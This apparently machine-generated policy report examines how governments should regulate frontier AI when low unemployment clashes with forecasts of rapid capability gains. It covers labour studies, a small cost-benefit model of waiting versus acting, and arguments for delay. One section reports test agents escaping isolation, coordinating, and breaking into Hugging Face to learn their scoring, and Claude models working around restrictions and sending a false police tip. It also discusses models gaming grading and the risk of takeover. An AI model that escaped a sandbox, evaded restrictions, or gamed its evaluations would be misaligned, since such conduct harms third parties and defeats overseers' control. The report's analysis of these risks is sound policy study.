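# Governing AI when current data look calm and forecasts warn of later danger

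## How present data and forecasts of danger can disagree

Governments often have to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while present data and forecasts disagree. In the United States, for example, unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), which is low by historical standards. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. By the group's definition, such AI could automate all white-collar work.

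This report concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering law exam questions. People fear harms that include mass job loss, AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. Some of these harms have already begun on a small scale, but others are only forecast, and legislators have to decide how much weight to give a forecast when current statistics show little harm.

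### Why both numbers can be right

The unemployment rate covers people who have no job and are looking for one. A new AI system can affect it only after companies adopt the system, rearrange work around it, and then hire fewer people or dismiss some, and those people fail to find other work. This probably takes at least months. A rate of 4.0% in November 2026 is therefore roughly what one would see whether Lifland and colleagues are wrong, or they are right and the systems arrive in autumn 2027. There is also disagreement about what the rate shows about the present job market. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the rate's small fall in November to people leaving the workforce, while Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks the job market is slowly improving.

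Unemployment is a lagging indicator of job loss, meaning that it changes only after jobs have been lost. A leading indicator tends to change beforehand. For AI, the natural candidates are tests of what models can do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task a model can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and a little over 3 hours on May 8, after METR had added a preview of Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic. Much of this doubling in under three weeks reflects the date on which one strong model entered the data. Task length is a leading indicator of job losses only if employers can turn test performance into finished work, which the test does not measure.

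Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on which harm it is compared with. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took an unintended action with real effects. A count of incidents lags the harms it records, but it may lead a larger harm of the same kind, just as small leaks sometimes come before a burst pipe.

Indicators can also look alarming when the long-run risk is low. In the November jobs data, the median time that unemployed Americans had been looking for work rose to 12.2 weeks, a five-year high. Berger shows that this rise, which some commentators took as bad news, came from falling unemployment. Almost all of the past year's fall was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, so those still unemployed had been looking for longer on average. Counts of AI incidents can be similarly misleading, because they can go up when more people use AI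 or when journalists pay more attention. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that press coverage of AI incidents varies a good deal between themes and over time. Taking burdensome measures in response to such a signal is a false alarm if the danger does not arrive, while a missed alarm is a failure to act in time against a danger that does.

Forecasters disagree with one another and revise their own forecasts, so there is no single forecast to compare with present data. In the survey that gives the METR figures above, a standing panel of AI experts answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more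 than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of its happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047.

Part of the two-decade gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes from wording, since the panel's definition includes a limit on price and requires a majority to agree. Part may also come from timing, because the panel answered half a year earlier, but most of the gap looks like real disagreement. The AI Futures Project has also changed its own assessment a lot in a short time. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's well-known scenario, in which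 AI takes over AI research during 2027 (they later revised this to about 75%). By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded, mainly from a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing, that the speed-up of AI progress by AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings use different measures, so they do not strictly conflict. Still, if a government had relaxed in February because progress looked disappointing, the same forecasters would have given it reason to hurry nine months later. Less than three months before the November finding, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

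### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma

In AI policy, this problem is usually called the evidence dilemma. The term appeared in January 2025 in the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and again in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote that edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed in the meantime.

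Evidence of danger can arrive late for several reasons. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave or how useful it will be in the world, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Developers also keep private much of what they know about their training data and what went wrong in training. Laws are slow to follow, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

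The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on harms from AI-generated media, for example, as robust by now, so legislators addressing those harms can use ordinary data. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. The extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Counts of past events cannot settle whether this will happen. From evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet operate in this way but were improving in the relevant abilities.

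David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described an older and more general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people could control the technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, according to a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it, which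 also makes it hard to change.

Collingridge's version shows more clearly than the evidence dilemma that waiting reduces the power to respond, as well as exposing people to harm. For example, developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. A regulator who learns a year later that the model is dangerous can do much less about it, despite knowing more.

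Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government that has not yet passed a rule can still pass it, drop it or write a better one. The same reasoning also favors keeping the technology open to change. Collingridge, as Genus and Stirling report, advised keeping options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units when many small ones would do the job. A regulator that waits remains free to leave the technology alone, but society may lose its freedom to change the technology in the meantime. The record of climate policy bears directly on which of these freedoms is harder to regain.

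### A small decision, worked through

A made-up example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a rule imposes a burden of 10 units, and the danger it guards against is real with probability 0.2. If the danger is real, it will do 100 units of harm unless the government passes the rule, which would prevent all of it. The government can pass the rule now or wait. If it waits, it will always eventually learn whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, then with probability *p* the government learns this only when the harm occurs, and with probability 1 − *p* it gets a warning early enough to pass the rule and prevent the harm.

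Acting now costs 10, whatever the truth turns out to be. Waiting costs nothing in the 80% of cases where there is no danger. In the other 20% it costs 100 if the harm comes first and 10 if the warning does. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.2 × (100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)) = 2 + 18*p*.

If warnings always come in time, *p* is 0, waiting costs 2, and acting costs 10. Waiting saves 8 because there is an 80% chance that the rule, which costs 10, will never be needed. This saving is the option value of waiting, and it shrinks as *p* rises. The two choices cost the same when 2 + 18*p* = 10, or when *p* is about 0.44. A government should wait if it thinks the harm, should it come, has less than a 44% chance of coming without usable warning, and act if it thinks the chance is higher.

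Now let the harm be 1,000 and leave everything else alone. The cost of waiting becomes 2 + 198*p*, and the break-even point drops to about 0.04. Waiting now makes sense only for someone who is at least 96% confident of a timely warning. In general, with a danger of probability *q*, a harm of *H* and a rule that costs *C*, the break-even value of *p* is *C*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(*H* − *C*)). The other inputs can move it just as far:

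| Case | Chance that the danger is real | Harm | Cost of the rule | Waiting is cheaper when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Larger harm | 0.2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Likelier danger | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Less likely danger | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | any value |
| Cheaper rule | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0.08 |

Two people can accept the same unemployment figure and the same forecast but want opposite policies, without either making a logical error. They disagree about some combination of how likely the danger is, whether warning will come in time, how large and how reversible the harm would be, and what would be lost by acting early.

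All four are hard to estimate for AI. The 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues is the chance that very capable systems arrive, so it can't replace the example's 0.2, which also depends on how likely such systems are to do serious damage. A law can take years, so a warning that arrives six months before the harm may not count as "in time." Reversibility reduces the effective size of the harm. If society could cheaply repair half of the damage in the starting case, the effective harm would be 50, and waiting would never cost more than acting, even with no warning.

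Besides compliance costs, early action can deprive people of benefits and leave a bad rule that is hard to repeal. The example also makes early action look better by assuming that the rule works. To put the worry about ineffective interventions into numbers, suppose that a rule written before the danger is well understood stops only half of the harm. Acting now in the starting case then means a loss of 10 from the rule plus an expected 10 from the remaining harm. The total of 20 is as high as the loss from waiting could ever be.

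The example also offers only two choices, but real governments have more. Xavier argues that public institutions should act on the best evidence they have, say openly what they do not know, watch the results and revise. In the example's terms, that means looking for steps that cost much less than 10 and make a timely warning more likely.

People take four broad positions on what to do when present data and forecasts disagree. Those who would wait for evidence expect early rules to be costly or badly aimed, and expect signs of real danger to appear in time to respond. Those who would act first think the harm itself may be the first clear sign, and that it could be too large or permanent to risk. Supporters of if-then commitments would decide the response now but apply it only if a model or a pattern of incidents crosses a stated threshold. Supporters of resilience would spend on defences that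 are worth having whichever forecast proves right, such as sturdier infrastructure and faster recovery from attacks. A government can combine these approaches. Xavier's proposal, for example, joins automatic triggers to layered safeguards and a review every three or six months.

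## What AI's labour, incident and capability data showed in late 2026

The labour market looked calm in late 2026 by most broad measures, and people who doubt forecasts of AI disruption often point to this. Some of that calm has little to do with AI, because the number of Americans who want work has almost stopped growing.

### Why unemployment can stay low

US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the jobs report the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published on December 4. Economists had mostly expected them to add more than 90,000. The unemployment rate still edged down to 4.0%, compared with 4.5% a year earlier. Over that year, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, as Carbonaro reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

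Jobs and unemployment can fall together partly because they are measured by different surveys, one of employers and one of households. Unemployment also depends on how many people are looking for work. In the household survey for November, the number of people with jobs rose by 22,000, but the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 178,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Welcome to the new zero’*). The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000, mostly because the labour force got smaller.

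"Breakeven" is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. If the labour force grows by 100,000 people a month and unemployment is 4%, breakeven is 96,000. If the labour force stops growing, breakeven is zero. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose estimates Lichtenberg cites, found that US breakeven peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023, fell to about 10,000 by July 2025, and averaged −3,000 over the last five months of that year. Other estimates are higher, with BofA Global Research putting breakeven at about 20,000. In August 2026, Oxford Economics put it at about 50,000 but expected it to reach zero in 2027. An ageing workforce is one reason for the decline, but the Dallas researchers stress immigration. In the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country each month than arrived.

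Berger thinks labour force growth has slowed but the labour force has probably not begun to shrink. BLS does not revise its old figures when the Census Bureau changes its population estimates, so the published numbers seem to show a loss of a million people over the past year. An experimental BLS series that corrects for this shows growth of 337,000, compared with more than a million the year before. The 337,000 increase works out at about 28,000 people a month and a breakeven of about 27,000 jobs a month, close to the BofA estimate.

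Weak hiring, including any caused by AI, is now much harder to see in the unemployment rate. If employers added no jobs for a year with breakeven job growth at its 2023 level of 250,000 a month, 3 million more people would be unemployed and the rate would rise by nearly two percentage points. With breakeven at 20,000, the increase would be 240,000 people, or little more than a tenth of a point. A sudden loss of several million jobs would still show. But if AI is slowly reducing the demand for workers while retirement and lower immigration reduce the supply, the two effects would largely cancel out in the headline rate.

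### Studies that look for AI's effect on jobs

A better approach is to look at which jobs people hold. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, did this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee released on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. They reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations would change unusually fast. To measure the change, they used a dissimilarity index. In its standard form this is

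*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ᵢ(0)|,

where *s*ᵢ(0) is occupation *i*'s share of all workers in the starting month and *s*ᵢ(*t*) is its share *t* months later. Suppose an economy has three occupations, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the workers, and the shares move to 45%, 32% and 23%. The differences are 5, 2 and 3 points, which add up to 10, and half of that is 5. So 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. (The halving is there because each worker who moves lowers one share and raises another.)

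The Yale team calculated the index monthly from the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to produce the unemployment rate. They compared the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the early years of computers and of the internet. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a Brookings article by co-authors of the study, reports that the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT. Over 33 months, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the unemployed did not come increasingly from exposed jobs. A year later, the lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

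The index records people's occupations but not what they do all day, so an accountant who hands half of the work to an AI model counts the same as before. Friedman, who writes a newsletter, makes a similar complaint about the study, that AI has changed work and economists' tools can't detect the change. The index also treats a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same occupation alike. Its makers accept that it might miss the equivalent of a small fire on the stove, but say it "would clearly detect if the house was burning down". That seems fair, and it is a good reason to take the October 2026 result seriously as evidence against mass displacement so far.

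*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the US would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing their jobs.

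Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to AI. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The old growth path comes from years when the labour force was growing faster, so some shortfall was likely even without AI, though slower labour force growth doesn't easily explain why other kinds of work kept growing. Comparing industries gives slightly better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level work's share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

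Even if all 1.5 million missing workers were unemployed and looking for work, on top of the present 6.9 million, the unemployment rate would be about 4.9%, which is below the US average since the Second World War. But many of them have probably taken other jobs, stayed in education or stopped looking.

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

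Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap has grown from 15% in data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and later 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusts for what was happening at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

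Like the Burning Glass researchers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. The declines are in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

The payroll result and the Yale result are compatible, because the young workers affected are a small part of the workforce. If they would normally make up 3% of all workers (an invented figure, but probably not an unrealistic one), a 19% shortfall among them is about 0.6% of total employment. Spread over several years, a change of that size would barely move the Yale index.

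*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) leaves open how much of the gap AI has caused. Two findings suggest that AI played a part. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and young workers in exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than the end of a pandemic boom. Other findings weaken the case. Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The gap also shrinks once the researchers account for the education an occupation requires. Something other than AI may be hurting graduate jobs in general, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what people learn from textbooks.

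Other studies have mostly found similar results. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, find a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and infer that AI has had only a slight effect on total unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them started in lower-paying sectors.

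*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests whether recent graduates' unemployment jumped in June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which Fairlie and Wu thought AI use at work might be common enough to matter. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result. This is compatible with the Census finding, because a graduate who wanted to be a software developer but works in a shop is not unemployed. Their data come from the Current Population Survey, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider too imprecise for small groups. Overall, entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has probably weakened, and AI is a plausible cause, but how much of the weakening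 it explains is unsettled.

Productivity figures are also inconclusive. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI, so they are weak evidence of whether it is useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Yet EconoTimes reports that, in another essay that month, he judged that about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of the Council, which had roughly 35 staff in his day. If he is right about both, offices could already be using AI for far more than they do.

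### The incidents of July to October 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running commands on a computer.) OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

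On October 9, Anthropic published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

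Judged only by the damage they did, these incidents were minor. The false tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of its models' actions minimal. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious, but criminals often break into companies' systems. Someone who tracked AI risk by adding up losses would have had little reason to change their approach in October 2026.

The behaviour is more worrying than the damage. Hundreds of agents got past the barriers around a test, coordinated with one another and attacked an outside company, and OpenAI wanted none of this. The break-in also looks like a near miss, because many organisations download models from Hugging Face and an intruder with worse aims could have tried to tamper with those models. The Philadelphia case shows that a developer can take weeks to notice what its own model has done, which matters a lot if the plan is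 to respond once incidents appear.

Some dispute that these were cases of AI "going rogue". In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, which discusses the Hugging Face break-in, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction, because it imagines a system intelligent enough to outwit everybody but unable to notice when a literal reading of its instructions has become absurd. (Archer is a philosopher who builds responsible-AI systems at Microsoft.) They say a truly general intelligence would question the instruction. Language models can't do this, in their view, because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of events their earlier context has set up, so a model whose context is a hacking test carries on hacking. On this account, the break-in shows the limits of the models' intelligence and gives no evidence of hostile aims.

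This fits METR's finding on motive quite well, since agents trying to find out how a test works are still, in a sense, taking the test. It's less clear that it should reassure anyone, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether the agents had aims of their own or were blindly continuing a story, and a more capable plot extender could do more harm. Archer and Suhendra do say that AI poses real risks. If their argument is right, limiting the situations and permissions that people give to agents is a better remedy than searching the models for secret goals. The supposed contradiction is also open to doubt. People can be brilliant at their work and never question its purpose, so it isn't obvious that great ability has to come with good judgement about ends.

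Until 2026, most of the evidence on such behaviour came from laboratory tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. This is not an estimate of probability. For one component, a model's awareness of itself and its situation, the balance of evidence was slightly negative. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptic might have expected a less cautious verdict.

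The most common weakness was that the tests were artificial, and none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for thinking that its results would carry over to real use. The incidents of July to October partly address this problem, because the websites and the victims were real. But the Hugging Face agents were in a hacking test, which hardly resembles ordinary office use, and no one has shown that they were deceiving OpenAI in pursuit of some long-term goal. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about the systems involved a year later.

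### From GPT-5 to ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had hoped for. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted one company's model would improve itself and leave all the others behind, whereas the leading models were performing at similar levels. Anyone who agreed had less reason to hurry with rules for frontier AI. In their October 2025 essay for Brookings, the Yale co-authors drew a similar lesson from the job figures. They thought AI's path looked more like the gradual spread described by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their thesis of "AI as normal technology" than like the rapid take-off in the AI 2027 scenario.

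This was partly right. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario. But disappointment with a product depends on people's expectations as well as its quality, and one release is a small sample. Later results on one difficult test show how quickly such an impression can become outdated.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 also rose, from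 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra.

The 30-point difference between Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model, so a score describes the whole system, not just the model. Developers also knew about the test and may have prepared for puzzles of this type. Nobody is paid to solve ARC puzzles, so a score of 79% does not mean that AI can now do 79% of some job. Even so, the test's designers chose tasks that people found manageable and AI did not, and most of that difference disappeared in eight months, so progress does not appear to have plateaued.

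### What forecasters expect

By the end of November 2026, aggregate labour data were still calm, but incident and capability data were not. What people expect next depends a good deal on which data they trust.

Economic forecasters mostly expect little change in US unemployment in 2027. Carbonaro reports that J.P. Morgan predicts a rate near 4.1%, the professional forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey predict an average of 4.3%, and the Congressional Budget Office predicts 4.5%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with mass job loss that year.

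The AI Futures Project gives more weight to capability. Its November update gives a 35–65% chance that systems will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. It also reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update relies mainly on METR's estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal company data and found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other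 developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check the main input to one of the most alarming forecasts.

Because unemployment lags, the economists' calm forecasts for 2027 do not contradict this one.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, closely fits this description. But that is still far from a takeover, which would require systems that can defeat serious efforts to stop them, and "high risk" is hard to compare with a forecast given as a percentage.

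Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani expect slower effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast models improve. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. ARC-AGI-3 and the well-specified tasks behind METR's estimate are both of the checkable kind.

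The case for slow change thus no longer depends on disappointing models, as some of the reaction to GPT-5 did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can accept every capability figure from November and still expect calm labour data for years. Lifland and colleagues expect the calm to end fairly soon after AI takes over AI research. Evidence on open-ended work would do more to separate the two views than a low unemployment rate does. If models become as good at managing a project or running a research programme as they now are at puzzles with a checkable answer, one of the main reasons for expecting slow change will no longer hold.

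## The case for waiting until harm is shown

People who want governments to wait mostly accept that AI can do harm. They doubt that anyone yet knows enough about the harms to write good rules, and they think bad rules do lasting damage. The view is influential in Washington. The Trump administration's 2026 framework for AI legislation builds on existing legal doctrines. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) approvingly quotes a description of it as "focused on harms rather than speculative risks".

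In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer writing as prof serious, opposes regulation that depends on "conjecture about capabilities, uses and consequences". He says he is comfortable working under engineering codes and statutes, including some that carry criminal penalties. The Royal Society's *Professor Sir Anthony Finkelstein Kt CBE FREng FRS* lists him as President of City St George's, University of London, and a former UK government Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security.

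Adam Thierer goes further in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), asking Congress to consider a temporary ban on certain new AI rules at federal, state and local level. Thierer is a policy scholar at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government.

### Harms that people can only imagine

People can measure and compare observed harms, but nothing limits the size of an imagined one. In the earlier worked example, raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 turned a good case for waiting into a good case for acting. Someone who fears an AI takeover can pick a number that justifies almost any restriction, and someone who imagines that slower AI would deprive the world of a cure for cancer, or let a hostile government get ahead, can justify almost any haste. If imagined harms can support every policy,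 they can't help a legislator choose between policies.

There are also reasons to expect people to overestimate danger. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, points out that printing, photography, cars and aeroplanes all caused alarm when they were new. He adds that regulators have lopsided incentives. If an approved drug kills someone, hearings and headlines follow, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved.

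A list of old panics is a selective sample, though, because it leaves out early warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. More importantly, a lot of evidence lies between conjecture and a count of injuries. Engineers calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and prof serious wants engineers to keep preventing failures that have "a credible technical basis". The disagreement is therefore about which forecasts have such a basis. Testers can measure a model's ability to break into computers before any criminal uses it. A permanent loss of human control is much harder to test for, although testers can check for some of the steps towards it, such as getting out of a restricted environment. A legislator who ignores a harm because its size is unknown is in effect guessing that it is zero.

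### Rules that fix early mistakes in place

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance", meaning applying existing law and gathering evidence before writing rules specific to AI. It warns of "targeting errors", where a rule bans useful things and still misses the real harm. US vehicle standards, for example, require a foot-operated brake, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months even to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020.

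Repealing a bad rule may not undo its effects. As prof serious argues, engineers design around a restriction while a technology is young, and their designs can outlast the restriction. He also worries that a restriction justified by uncertainty will prevent the experiments that would reduce that uncertainty.

Some definitions in AI law have already aged badly. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have counted, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Serious harm to property is one ground for reporting, but "property" in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects. The Act, as passed in 2024, also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have since made models much more capable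 by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a count of training calculations does not include that extra computation.

These examples show that rules go out of date, but not that governments should wait to make them. Regulators wrote the brake standard for ordinary cars long after cars were new, and it still became a problem. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong, and ICLE itself recommends expiry clauses for future AI rules. The objection about effects on design is harder to answer, because an expiry date doesn't help engineers who have already built around the rule.

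One worry is that early rules favor incumbents, because big companies can more easily afford lawyers. Thierer notes that many state bills define "artificial intelligence" differently, so a small firm selling in several states could face several sets of duties. But much of that cost comes from differences between state rules, and it would remain if every state waited ten years and then legislated separately. The largest figure ICLE cites, more than $1 trillion over a decade, is an estimate for conflicting state privacy laws. A single early federal rule would avoid most of the cost of conflicting state laws.

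Whom a rule covers also matters. Colorado's law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions applies to many small firms. A rule covering only developers of frontier AI would fall mainly on incumbents, some of which lobby for delay. But the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricting who may use the best models could concentrate power, which seems a reasonable concern.

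### Gans's model of learning from use

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), the economist Joshua Gans turns this observation into a formal argument for faster adoption. He models a government that chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

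Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. AI is either harmless or harmful, and if it is harmful each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The government doesn't know which is true. It starts with a probability *µ* that AI is harmful, and it can learn more only by letting people use AI. If AI is harmful and first-period adoption is *x*, the government sees a sign of harm with probability *x*. Full adoption therefore reveals the truth for certain, and zero adoption reveals nothing. If no sign appears, the government lowers its estimate to

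*µ*(1 − *x*) / (*µ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *µ*).

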